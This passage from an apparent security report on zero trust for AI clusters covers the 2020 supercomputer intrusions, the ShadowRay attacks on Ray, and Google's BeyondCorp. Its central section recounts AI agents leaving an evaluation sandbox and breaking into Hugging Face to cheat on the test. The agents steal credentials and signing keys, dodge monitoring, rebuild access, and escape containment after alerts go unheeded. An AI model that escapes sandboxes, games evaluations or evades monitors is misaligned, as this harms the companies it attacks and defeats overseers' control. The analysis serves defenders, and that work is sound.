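Every centre that had a serious scare replaced credentials. ARCHER cancelled all existing passwords and SSH keys and, as Vumetric's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020) reports, advised users to change them on any other system where they used the same ones. Users would need both a password and a key with a passphrase when ARCHER returned, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The server could enforce only the password, because it can't detect whether a key has a passphrase. The password would stop a thief who had only the key file, but users type it into the login node, where an intruder with root can record it.

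KIT went further and barred SSH keys altogether when its machines returned in June, which broke the automated workflows that depended on unattended logins. By 13 August it had introduced one-time codes from a hardware token or an app and allowed keys again under central management. A key for interactive work now also needs a code, at most once an hour. A key for automation needs no code, but it can run only a single command, and KIT's operations team has to approve it.

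This is a sensible way to handle unattended jobs, because KIT limits what a stolen key can do instead of trying to prove who is holding it. Staff have to spend time on each approval, and KIT gives no figures on how many thefts or misuses the arrangement has prevented.

### Ray clusters with no login

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads a Python program over many machines. AI developers use it to train and run models. A user submits a job through a web interface, and Ray runs whatever code the job contains. For years this interface did not verify users' identities, so anyone who could connect to it could run code on the cluster. The security firm Bishop Fox was among those who reported the missing login in 2023.

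Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running programs, reported in March 2024 that attackers were already using the gap. It named the campaign ShadowRay and traced the earliest activity to 5 September 2023, before the public disclosure. It found hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers. Most of the clusters were running cryptocurrency miners or gave the attackers a remote command line.

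Oligo also found many credentials on the clusters, including database passwords, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Job histories showed that attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords. For most of the other credentials, Oligo shows only that the attackers could have taken them. Its estimate that the hardware was worth almost a billion dollars is also rough. It appears to rest on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, which are weak evidence of what the attackers earned.

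### The second campaign

On 18 November 2025, two Oligo researchers described a new campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). They attribute it to different attackers, who may have been active since September 2024. They report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Only some of these servers were vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to observe attackers. The size of the increase is uncertain, because a chart in the same article gives it as tenfold, which would imply a starting figure above 20,000.

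The attackers limited their cryptocurrency mining to about 60% of a cluster's processors so that legitimate work would continue and nobody would investigate. They disguised the miners as system processes and hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. They also used compromised clusters to search for more victims and to flood other servers with traffic. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, and they moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours.

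Once inside, the attackers used Ray, which is designed to run programs across a cluster, to run their own program on each of the other nodes without having to break into them. Firewall rules between nodes would have done little to stop this, since the scheduler needs to reach all of them. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes. On another victim's server, the attackers had access to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took database credentials, but say only that they could have stolen models.

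### A vulnerability or a deployment error?

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run other people's code, the company reasoned, so anyone who can reach the interface can do only what the design already allows. In its view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and the operator is responsible for keeping strangers out. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect the surrounding network, but it promised to add one as an extra layer.

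The argument is coherent, but it relies on the perimeter model that zero trust is meant to replace, and it depends on operators knowing that the perimeter is their responsibility. Oligo found that many didn't. Some official deployment instructions encouraged users to make the interface listen on every network connection, which could expose it to the internet. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, marked the entry "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. The lack of a login didn't make users more careful either, since the number of exposed servers rose. It is fair to Anyscale to call any single case a deployment error, but with hundreds of thousands of servers exposed, a good part of the blame lies with the default setting.

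Anyscale added a token-based login to Ray three days after the second report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that open-source Ray had not enforced any authentication until then. The new login was off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered that default as a separate flaw, but the entry was withdrawn within a week, partly because the vendor's security model did not treat it as a vulnerability (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still lists the original entry as disputed, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

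According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Every user and node shares one token, which does not expire and which Ray by default stores unencrypted in a file. The login would keep out the strangers behind both campaigns, but it doesn't distinguish between users. To shut out one person, an operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else. Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes can use Kubernetes permissions for individual users instead.

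### Different routes, different defences

Requiring each user to log in would have blocked the attackers' route into the Ray clusters, because they had no credentials. A firewall in front of the interface would also have blocked it. Neither measure would have made much difference in the 2020 attacks, because the supercomputers already required a login and the intruders used valid keys.

A second factor helps most at login, because a stolen key file is no longer enough to get in. Expiry helps with old keys that nobody remembers, but a thief can still use a one-day key on the day it is valid. Neither stops an intruder with root on a login node from taking over a session that a user has already opened. The defence then has to limit what the intruder can reach, for example by blocking SSH connections from the login node to other centres, or by tying a key to one command, as KIT does.

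An attack can also combine the two routes. Oligo found private SSH keys on compromised Ray clusters, and attackers could have used them to log in to other machines as legitimate users. Adding a login to such a cluster keeps out new intruders, but the operator also has to replace the exposed keys.

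## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and moved between several of its clusters. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability when they got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. No person told them to attack Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to cheat, because they had inferred that the company might store the solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

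Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed timelines, so readers can trace individual credentials from theft to use, which was never possible for the supercomputer attacks of 2020. The systems involved were not a training cluster, but they ran on Kubernetes, as many training clusters do, and the agents got in through the processing of outside datasets, which training clusters also do.

### From an uploaded dataset to several clusters

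Hugging Face's production servers automatically process datasets that users upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this processing to run code on a worker, one of the programs that process the datasets. The attacking agents then gained control of the node the worker ran on, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

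According to a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the agents first read credentials from a worker at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command on a worker at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator or host-level access in more than one cluster. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The table follows the credentials through OpenAI's timeline. The last column is an inference from what each credential opened. Workload identity, one of the controls in that column, is a short-lived cryptographic identity issued to a program instead of a person.

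| Boundary crossed | Credential | Scope | Control that would narrow its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet to user accounts | 14 user tokens exposed in a public dataset | Write access to the owners' accounts | Automatic revocation of exposed tokens; expiry dates |
| Uploaded dataset to production worker | None; the agents exploited flaws in the processing | The worker's files and stored credentials | A sealed environment for each upload, with no production credentials inside |
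| Worker to private data | Service tokens and cloud storage keys from the worker | Private dataset rows and a cloud storage bucket | A workload identity that opens only the dataset in hand |
| Worker to its node | Kubernetes tokens that the worker could request | A privileged program on the node and, through it, root | No right to request other programs' tokens; no privileged programs on nodes that handle uploads |
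| One cluster towards others | Secret for the tool that manages access to clusters | A list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations and administrator-level read access | A separate credential for each cluster, stored where workers can't read it |
| Outside machine to internal network | Key for the company's virtual private network (VPN) | Network access to protected code repositories | A key tied to one registered device |
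| Internal network to source code | Code-hosting key stored in a cluster | Every repository open to the application that used the key | A read-only key for each repository |
| Outside machine to private storage | Token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material | A private file in a user's account | Signing hardware that never releases the key |

The secret for the access-management tool had the same effect as the forgotten administrator key in the 1,000-node example. Hugging Face had separate clusters, but a worker that handled strangers' files could read this secret, which led towards dozens of destinations, so the agents didn't have to attack each cluster from scratch.

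OpenAI reports that an agent in the same intrusion obtained a node's temporary credentials and could use them to read information about that node and its pod, the group of containers running there. Kubernetes denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets. This is only one case, and other agents found other ways forward, but it is direct evidence that least privilege worked as intended here, because the credentials' narrow scope limited what the agent could do with them.

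The agents used a key to enroll an outside machine in Hugging Face's VPN, which got them past the network restrictions around the company's code repositories. This shows a weakness of the perimeter model. The agents had already been using the machine as a base for the attack. It was a test application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and required no login. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached.

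### Detection and damage

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to pick out important events from security logs. The company says it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals. The company's notice of Thursday 16 July says only that this happened earlier in the week, so the agents had probably gone undetected for most of the weekend. The pseudonymous blogger knightmare (2026) says in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* that the company's tools had linked some of the signals but the alert did not reach the engineer on call. This is a secondary account, but it fits with Hugging Face's later promise to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

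Investigators then had far more evidence than they could read. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reports 17,613 recovered actions, in about 6,280 groups, starting at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents spent the first part of this period on the outside machine. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

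Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of days. The first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the logs, which were full of genuine attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A defender who plans to rely on a model in an emergency should test beforehand whether it will process attack logs.

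According to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was the ExploitGym solutions, which were stored in five datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and found its container images and published packages clean.

Hugging Face's internal losses were more serious than its first notice suggested. That notice, written while the assessment was still under way, mentioned "several credentials". OpenAI later listed production database credentials, tokens for the staff messaging system, cloud keys and dozens of keys for other companies' services. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. In one of them, they changed the code and proposed the change, which triggered an automated test run. The proposal was closed without reaching a release, so OpenAI's account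 is consistent with the finding that published software was clean. But the same access would have helped an intruder who wanted to insert malicious code into that software.

### What machine speed changes

On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents carried out 7,677 of the recovered actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That averages about one every 11 seconds. Many of the attempts presumably failed, so the number measures effort more than progress. But failure set the agents back very little. Hugging Face says that machine-speed attacks make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attacker can test more paths and replace a failed one sooner, and the defender has more evidence to interpret.

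The agents also worked in parallel. Redwood Research, which investigated the case with METR, another independent group, counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. The agents shared findings on an improvised message board, so the rest could use a credential that one agent stole. The first production credentials from Hugging Face were on the board at 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the agents first read a worker's secrets.

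Operators usually choose a credential's lifetime by weighing inconvenience to users against the time a thief would have. A thief working by hand at one action a minute (an invented figure) could take 60 actions with a one-hour credential. At their average pace on 11 July, the agents could take 320 in the same hour and would reach 60 in about 11 minutes. KIT allows an hour between one-time codes for interactive SSH keys, which is strict by the standards of research computing but would still give an attacker this fast enough time for hundreds of actions.

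Shorter credential lifetimes would still have helped in places, because the agents did not use everything they took immediately. They took the VPN key at 20:18 on 11 July and enrolled the outside machine at 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later. If the key had expired after a day, they would have needed another, though they could perhaps have got one because they still had access to the clusters. An intruder who controls a running program can keep collecting the new credentials issued to it, however briefly each one lasts.

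Expiry gives even less protection once an intruder has the signing key, such as the MUNGE key on Slurm clusters, because the intruder can then make new credentials. On 13 July, agents stole a key used to sign administrator tokens for OpenAI's package server, the internal service that supplied software to the test environment. Six days later, agents in another test found the key material that the first group had left behind and used it to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted. Only replacing the signing key would have prevented this.

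Removing the intruder is harder for the same reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes how the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. If responders revoke credentials one at a time, the intruder can use one that still works to steal replacements. Responders need to know which credentials each compromised machine could read, and to revoke them all at nearly the same time. An inventory of those credentials drawn up during the attack will probably be too late.

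### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen the message board and unauthorised internet access a month earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance.

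The agents' activity then overloaded the package server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw it had found and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. The repair had closed one route, but the server still had an outside connection that the agents could exploit.

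On 27 June the detection tool raised an alert and staff correctly identified its source, but this made no difference because nobody stopped the work. OpenAI does not say whether the staff on call lacked the authority to stop it or had the authority and misjudged the danger. Its plan to spell out who may stop a run suggests that the authority was unclear. A monitoring team needs the power to halt an expensive experiment without first proving that an attack is under way, and managers who will accept some false alarms.

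OpenAI's next important alert, on 19 July, shows how much damage agents can do while people investigate. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, according to OpenAI's timeline. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they gained root on a node. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That was quick compared with many investigations of human intruders, but it came almost three hours after the agents had read the secrets.

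### Hugging Face's repairs and admission controls

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to change their access tokens. There is some evidence that the first replacements were timely. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Matching these credentials also helped the companies realise they were investigating the same intrusion.

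The notice also mentions "stricter admission controls" but doesn't describe the new rules. To start a pod in Kubernetes, a program sends a request to the control server. The server first checks who sent it and whether that account may create pods. Admission control then examines the contents of the request. An operator can write a rule that rejects any request for a pod with full privileges on its host or read access to the host's disk, even if the account is allowed to create pods.

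Early on 12 July, the agents created a pod of this kind in a connected cluster, giving it access to the host's disk, network and processes. A suitable admission rule would have refused the request. A permission check alone can't distinguish this request from a harmless one if the account is allowed to create both kinds of pod.

Kubernetes applies admission control when something asks to create or change an object, so it does not prevent an authorised account from reading stored secrets or govern what a pod does after it starts. On 11 July the agents had reached root on a node by entering a privileged program that was already running, and a new rule would not have removed that program by itself. An intruder with full administrator rights may also be able to switch the rules off. Operators therefore also need to keep permissions narrow and remove exceptions that administrators granted in the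 past.

### What OpenAI changed, and the evidence so far

OpenAI staff first blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started rebuilding the compromised cluster. They later removed the package server from this part of the research environment.

As a longer-term change, OpenAI says it is restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk programs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, the route the agents used. These programs must run in virtual machines, with independent network controls around the virtual machine and the cluster.

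OpenAI also now uses language models to monitor other models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that responders "are expected to" pause, and presents fully automatic shutdown as a goal.

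The rule for severe alerts would have helped on 19 July if the 12:03 alert had counted as severe and reached staff at once. They would then have had to clear it or pause the work by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents had read the secrets. The alert might not have counted as severe, because it came from a conventional security tool rather than the new monitoring. Even an hour's delay, with 30 minutes to notify and 30 to decide, allows about 320 actions at the pace of 11 July.

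OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because OpenAI ran it on an attack it had already studied, after improving its monitors' ability to spot the behaviour in question. The result shows that the monitors can recognise this attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a new one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

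OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Operators can use this result to make their own agents safer, but clusters still need their other defences against outsiders who run models without those instructions.

The independent review by METR and Redwood Research does not establish whether OpenAI's repairs work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and Redwood says the planned repairs were outside the review's scope. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and help identify improvements. The best evidence on an actual repair is discouraging, because the rebuilt package server held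 for about a day at most after the evaluations restarted. OpenAI's later changes are much broader and don't depend on fixing one flaw, but a fair test would have capable agents attack the new environment without knowing about its monitors in advance.

### An isolation failure or a new kind of threat?

Many security engineers find the case rather familiar. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a major operational failure. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents access to a shared service with its own network connection, although engineers have known for decades to expect sandboxes to fail and to limit the damage when they do. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) puts more weight on the missed warnings.

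Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* extends the argument to Hugging Face's side. Akamai, which sells security services, breaks the attack into seven steps, including reading credentials from a running program and finding one that gave far too much access. It says none of the steps would have surprised anyone in a 2015 penetration-testing report. That is largely true of how the agents moved between machines, but it underrates how they got in. They found several flaws that defenders did not know about, and few human teams could have found and combined so many in a few days.

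OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The company has some interest in this description, because a new kind of threat makes it look less at fault than a badly designed sandbox would. According to Axios, however, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Willison, a software developer, concludes that the best models without extra safeguards will find an exploit if one exists.

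The two sides disagree less about remedies than about urgency. OpenAI writes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication. Horatau would presumably agree. If the familiar account is complete, an operator can repair these weaknesses at the usual pace, starting with the most exposed systems. The timings at Hugging Face suggest this is too slow. A worker there could read a secret that led to other clusters. Such a flaw might go unexploited for years at a company whose attackers work by hand, but the agents found and used it within about eight hours of running their first command.

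## Google's move from a trusted network to per-request checks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past the network restrictions around its private code by enrolling an outside machine in the company's VPN. Google spent much of the 2010s trying to make that kind of position inside a network useless to an intruder. Its BeyondCorp project moved employees off a trusted internal network, and BeyondProd applied the same idea to the programs in its data centres. Google's engineers published the design in unusual detail, including the problems they had with it.

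### Why Google gave up its trusted network

In 2009, intruders broke into Google and several other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page that promotes the BeyondCorp model, the attack led Google to rethink how employees reach internal applications.

Google's own accounts put more weight on changes in how people worked. Ward and Beyer (2014) don't mention Aurora in *BeyondCorp*, the first of a series of papers by Google employees. They argue that the perimeter model no longer suited staff who worked from many places and on many kinds of device. Google (2019) dates its change of mind to 2011 and lists productivity first among its reasons, because employees were increasingly working from homes, hotels and coffee shops. Aurora may well have made the project urgent, but the project was probably much easier to fund because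 it also made remote work easier.

### One request from an employee

Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer who opens the company's code-review site on her laptop, perhaps from a coffee shop. She doesn't need a VPN. The site's public address leads to the access proxy, a server in front of Google's internal applications. In NIST's terms, the proxy is the policy enforcement point.

The laptop first identifies itself with a certificate. Google issues one to each machine it has bought and manages, provided the machine is listed correctly in its device inventory. The matching private key can be stored in a security chip that signs messages with the key but never releases it. The certificate only points to the laptop's record in the inventory and grants no access by itself.

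The proxy then sends the engineer to a login page, where she enters her password and a second factor. She receives a short-lived token and returns to the proxy, which can now identify both her and the laptop. A policy engine checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed machine in good standing, and that she and the laptop each have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the engine denies the request. It repeats these checks for every request she makes.

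*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that if the checks pass, the proxy removes the engineer's credential before it forwards the request. An intruder who controlled the code-review server therefore could not collect engineers' credentials and replay them elsewhere. The proxy and the server also authenticate each other, so the server can reject requests that did not come through the proxy.

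The steps are almost the same in a Google office. The laptop joins an "unprivileged" network that connects to the internet and a few basic services, so being in the building gives the engineer no extra access.

### When the laptop's condition changes

The trust level makes the authentication continuous. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a program called the Trust Inferer, which assigns each device to a tier. Each application requires a minimum tier. The program uses an inventory that receives about three million changes a day from more than 15 sources, including data on patch levels, installed software and security scans. It recalculates a device's tier when the device's record changes or when the device stops sending updates, since an intruder might switch off the reporting software.

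If the engineer's laptop falls behind on minor patches, she may lose access to some applications. If it lacks a critical patch or its antivirus software reports an infection, it may be able to contact only the services that repair it. A laptop that Google knows to be stolen gets no access. The policy engine uses the current tier at each request, so nobody has to find and close her open sessions one by one.

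A change of tier usually reaches the proxy in less than a second, but Google has to poll some sources that can't send updates, which can add several minutes. New rules take longer. To protect against an exploitable flaw in plug-ins shipped with Chrome, Google wrote a rule that sent out-of-date browsers to an update page, and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. That is quick for a large company, but slow against attackers as fast as the agents at Hugging Face.

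Google also uses the inventory to revoke device credentials. If it suspects that someone has copied a laptop's private key, it lowers the laptop's tier. Cittadini and colleagues point out that the inventory helps even if a thief steals the key that signs certificates, because a newly forged certificate doesn't work until the inventory lists it. A similar check might have stopped the forged administrator token at OpenAI's package server.

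Google checks some connections less often. Remote desktop software is sensitive to delay, so Google checks the policy when a session starts, then lets the traffic bypass the proxy. An operator who checks identity only when a training job starts makes the same compromise.

### Stolen logins and hijacked sessions

Until 2017, Google employees used one-time codes from an app as their second factor, according to Krebs on Security (2018). A fake login page can collect such a code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Google replaced the codes with mandatory security keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer. When the user presses a button on the key, it signs a message tied to the address of the site in the browser. The real site rejects a signature made for a fake address.

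*Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and three of their Google colleagues, analysed a two-year deployment that began inside the company and reported gains in security and user satisfaction. The deployment covered a workforce of more than 50,000, according to CyberScoop. HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* gives the result people usually quote, that attackers compromised no accounts after Google extended the keys to all 85,000 workers.

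That result has no comparison group, and it includes only compromises that Google detected. Google was also tightening its device checks in the same years, so the keys may not fully explain the result. As a rough guide to what an ordinary second factor would achieve, the Microsoft study's rate of 0.0079% implies about seven compromised accounts out of 85,000. But the two studies cover different periods and different attackers, and the difference between zero and seven accounts is too small to measure the keys' advantage precisely. The stronger argument for security keys is that their design defeats fake login pages.

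Security keys protect the login but not the session that follows. BeyondCorp partly protects the session because its proxy, unlike most websites, requires the laptop's certificate as well as the engineer's token. A thief who copies the token to another computer still lacks the certificate's private key, which is held in the laptop's chip.

Device Bound Session Credentials, a web standard that Google proposed in 2024, would bring similar protection to ordinary websites. When a user logs in, the browser creates a key pair in the device's secure hardware and gives the site the public key. The session cookie lasts only minutes, and the browser must prove that it still holds the private key each time it renews the cookie. A thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it. The standard would suit a cluster's web portal, but it doesn't cover SSH.

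Google can act quickly on a change in a device partly because it runs the inventory, the login service and the proxy itself. Many companies buy these from different suppliers, so one supplier's product may detect that a laptop is infected while another's keeps the laptop's session open. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives services a standard way to notify one another when a session is revoked or a device stops meeting policy, but it helps only if the receiving service acts on the message.

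These checks don't reliably catch malware running on the engineer's own laptop. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *BeyondCorp* that a security measure is only as secure as the other systems it trusts. Malware inside her browser sends requests from the right machine, with the right key and a fully patched operating system, so it can pass every check on each request. The policy engine will detect the infection only if it changes something that Google measures. Until then, the damage depends on how much the engineer is allowed to access.

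### The same checks for programs

BeyondProd checks a program and the server it runs on, instead of an employee and her laptop. A program can't type a password, so Google gives it a workload identity through Borg, the scheduler that inspired Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes the process. When someone asks Borg to run a program under a particular identity, Borg's controller checks that the person may use that identity, then sends a certificate and private key to the machine that will run the program. When two programs communicate, each verifies the other's certificate, which is called mutual authentication.

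Google's system is much better than MUNGE's single shared key. An intruder with root on one machine should get only the identities of the programs running there. When two programs connect, each also checks that the issuer of the other's certificate was authorized to issue it for that identity. Borg's controller, which Google runs on dedicated machines, remains a very attractive target because it issues identities to workloads.

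Google Cloud adds two checks before a program receives its identity. It first verifies that the server started with approved software, including the firmware of its baseboard management controller. It also verifies that a second engineer reviewed the program's code and that a trusted build system built the finished program.

The best illustration is a call from Gmail to the service that stores users' contacts, an example from Google Cloud's 2024 description of its infrastructure. After a user logs in, a central identity service gives Gmail a short-lived ticket with that user's name on it. Gmail sends the ticket with its request and proves its own identity with its certificate. The receiving service then checks four things:

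- Gmail's certificate is valid and nobody has revoked it.
- Gmail has permission to call this service.
- The ticket is valid.
- The user named on it may see the data.

Without the ticket, Gmail could ask for anybody's contacts at any time.

An intruder who connects a machine to Google's internal network without credentials can send messages to the contacts service, try to overload it or look for a flaw in the code that handles new connections. The service will not return any contacts, because the intruder has no certificate and fails the first check. If an intruder takes over Gmail's program, which has a genuine certificate and receives tickets from users who are active at the time, the intruder could probably read those users' contacts, but not everyone's.

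An intruder's position in the network may matter more on the fastest links. Google encrypts communication between workloads but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within a data centre's physical defences. Google doesn't name the exempt workloads, but accelerators that exchange gradients are an obvious candidate. An intruder who could tap an unencrypted link might be able to read its data without a certificate.

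Google's "short-lived" credentials could still last for hours or days. In 2017, an employee's certificate for internal services lasted 20 hours, and Borg replaced a workload's certificate about every two days. Many certificates for production machines had no expiry date because Google feared that a wrong clock could cause an outage. For these, it relied on a list of revoked certificates that it sent to every machine. With lifetimes this long, stopping an active intruder depends on revoking certificates.

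Google checks a program's code at deployment, so this check, like Kubernetes admission control, does not protect against an intruder who later takes over an approved program. Google also isolates programs that handle untrusted files. One tool, gVisor, intercepts a program's calls to the operating system, which makes it harder for a compromised program to attack the host.

Other operators can use SPIFFE, the open standard for workload identity. It defines a common format for naming programs and for the short-lived certificates or tokens that carry those names. An operator can therefore write a rule such as "the evaluation job may read this checkpoint" without listing network addresses. Kaczorowski and Baker's *BeyondProd* suggests open-source substitutes for other parts of Google's system, including Istio for mutual authentication and Kubernetes admission controllers for checks on code.

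### Moving employees off the old network

Google could not simply shut down its trusted network, because nobody had a full list of what depended on it. Ward and Beyer describe how engineers sampled traffic from every network switch in the company and compared it with the new network's rules. The engineers also installed monitoring software that applied those rules locally on employees' computers.

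At first the monitor only recorded the connections that the new network would have refused. If more than 99.9% of a computer's traffic complied for 30 consecutive days, the computer became a candidate for the move. Above 99.99%, the monitor began to block the non-compliant traffic, and the user could turn the blocking off if it broke something. After 30 successful days with blocking on, the computer was ready to move. The higher threshold limited disruption, since any blocked connection could be to something important, such as a payroll system. A hypothetical computer that opens 10,000 connections a day would lose up to ten of them at 99.9%, but at most one at 99.99%.

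*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to deploy certificate-based login to its office network, and several more years to make the device tiers available for assigning computers to networks. Once browser-based applications were behind the proxy, however, an automatic process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year.

Applications that didn't run in a browser were harder to move to this system. Some design software depended on NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, which lacked the encryption and authentication that Google wanted. Other tools opened direct connections to their servers or had to contact a licence server. Google moved home directories from NFS to local disks with cloud backups, and built encrypted tunnels for many of the remaining tools. The proxy checked the user and device before a tunnel opened.

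Employees whose work still depended on the old network could get a temporary exemption. Osborn and colleagues write that each exception for a service had a named owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. Google also opened gaps in the new network for a few essential services, but only if their owners had a concrete plan to comply. Even so, some exceptions lasted much longer than planned. In 2020 and 2021 Google was moving specialised work from the privileged network to its VPN, which BeyondCorp was supposed to make unnecessary.

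BeyondCorp's share of the issues that reached technical support fell from an initial 0.8% to 0.3% by 2017. Peck and colleagues also say it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. These are good results for a change that affected the whole company, although they leave out time employees lost solving problems on their own. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that the time saved on VPNs easily outweighed the project's cost, but they don't publish the calculation.

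Osborn and colleagues warn that the new system could also lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications if the records for a tiny fraction of devices were wrong. According to eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*, Google had to combine its many asset lists into a master inventory and redefine job roles to match the access people needed.

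### What a training cluster could copy

Google had advantages that few AI developers share. It managed its employees' laptops, made the browser and wrote the scheduler. It built mutual authentication into the software library that its programs already used to communicate, so most teams had little to do. A company that trains on rented machines, with Slurm and other people's drivers, can't change all of those layers. A commentator quoted by Duo, a security company, advises businesses to treat BeyondProd as a model rather than an architecture, because many other companies don't have Google's conditions. Google does sell products that approximate it. Google Cloud's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* matches each principle to products for its customers, including one that removes the need to store credentials for their workloads.

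There is also little evidence that the design reduced intrusions. Osborn and colleagues believe that BeyondCorp "substantially improved the security posture of Google", but they don't give the number of intrusions before and after the change, and Google now sells products based on the design. The migration figures are more useful because Google could count them directly, but they only measure disruption to employees.

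The access and management zones of a cluster could adopt much of BeyondCorp without slowing training. A proxy in front of the login nodes, the scheduler and the management controllers would handle a small amount of traffic from people, and could check the device as well as the user. Someone with a copied SSH key, as in the 2020 attacks, would then also need a registered laptop.

Per-request checks are harder to apply to storage. A storage service that checked both a job's identity and a ticket from the job's owner would be far safer than a file system that accepts whatever user ID a node sends. But Google dealt with NFS mostly by getting rid of it, and a cluster that has to feed thousands of accelerators can't move its checkpoints to local disks and an online file-sharing service.

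Code review would meet more resistance from researchers, who may change a training program several times a day and would not want to wait for a colleague's approval each time. An operator could require review only for programs that read finished weights or process outside data, and let experiments run under identities that can access only one project's files.

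## Isambard-AI: zero trust on a national AI supercomputer

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs Isambard-AI, one of the UK's national machines for AI research. Isambard-AI entered full service in July 2025 and has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor and a GPU from Nvidia. Its users come from universities, government, start-ups and small companies. Google could check every employee's laptop because it bought and managed them all, but BriCS has to admit outside users on laptops it doesn't manage.

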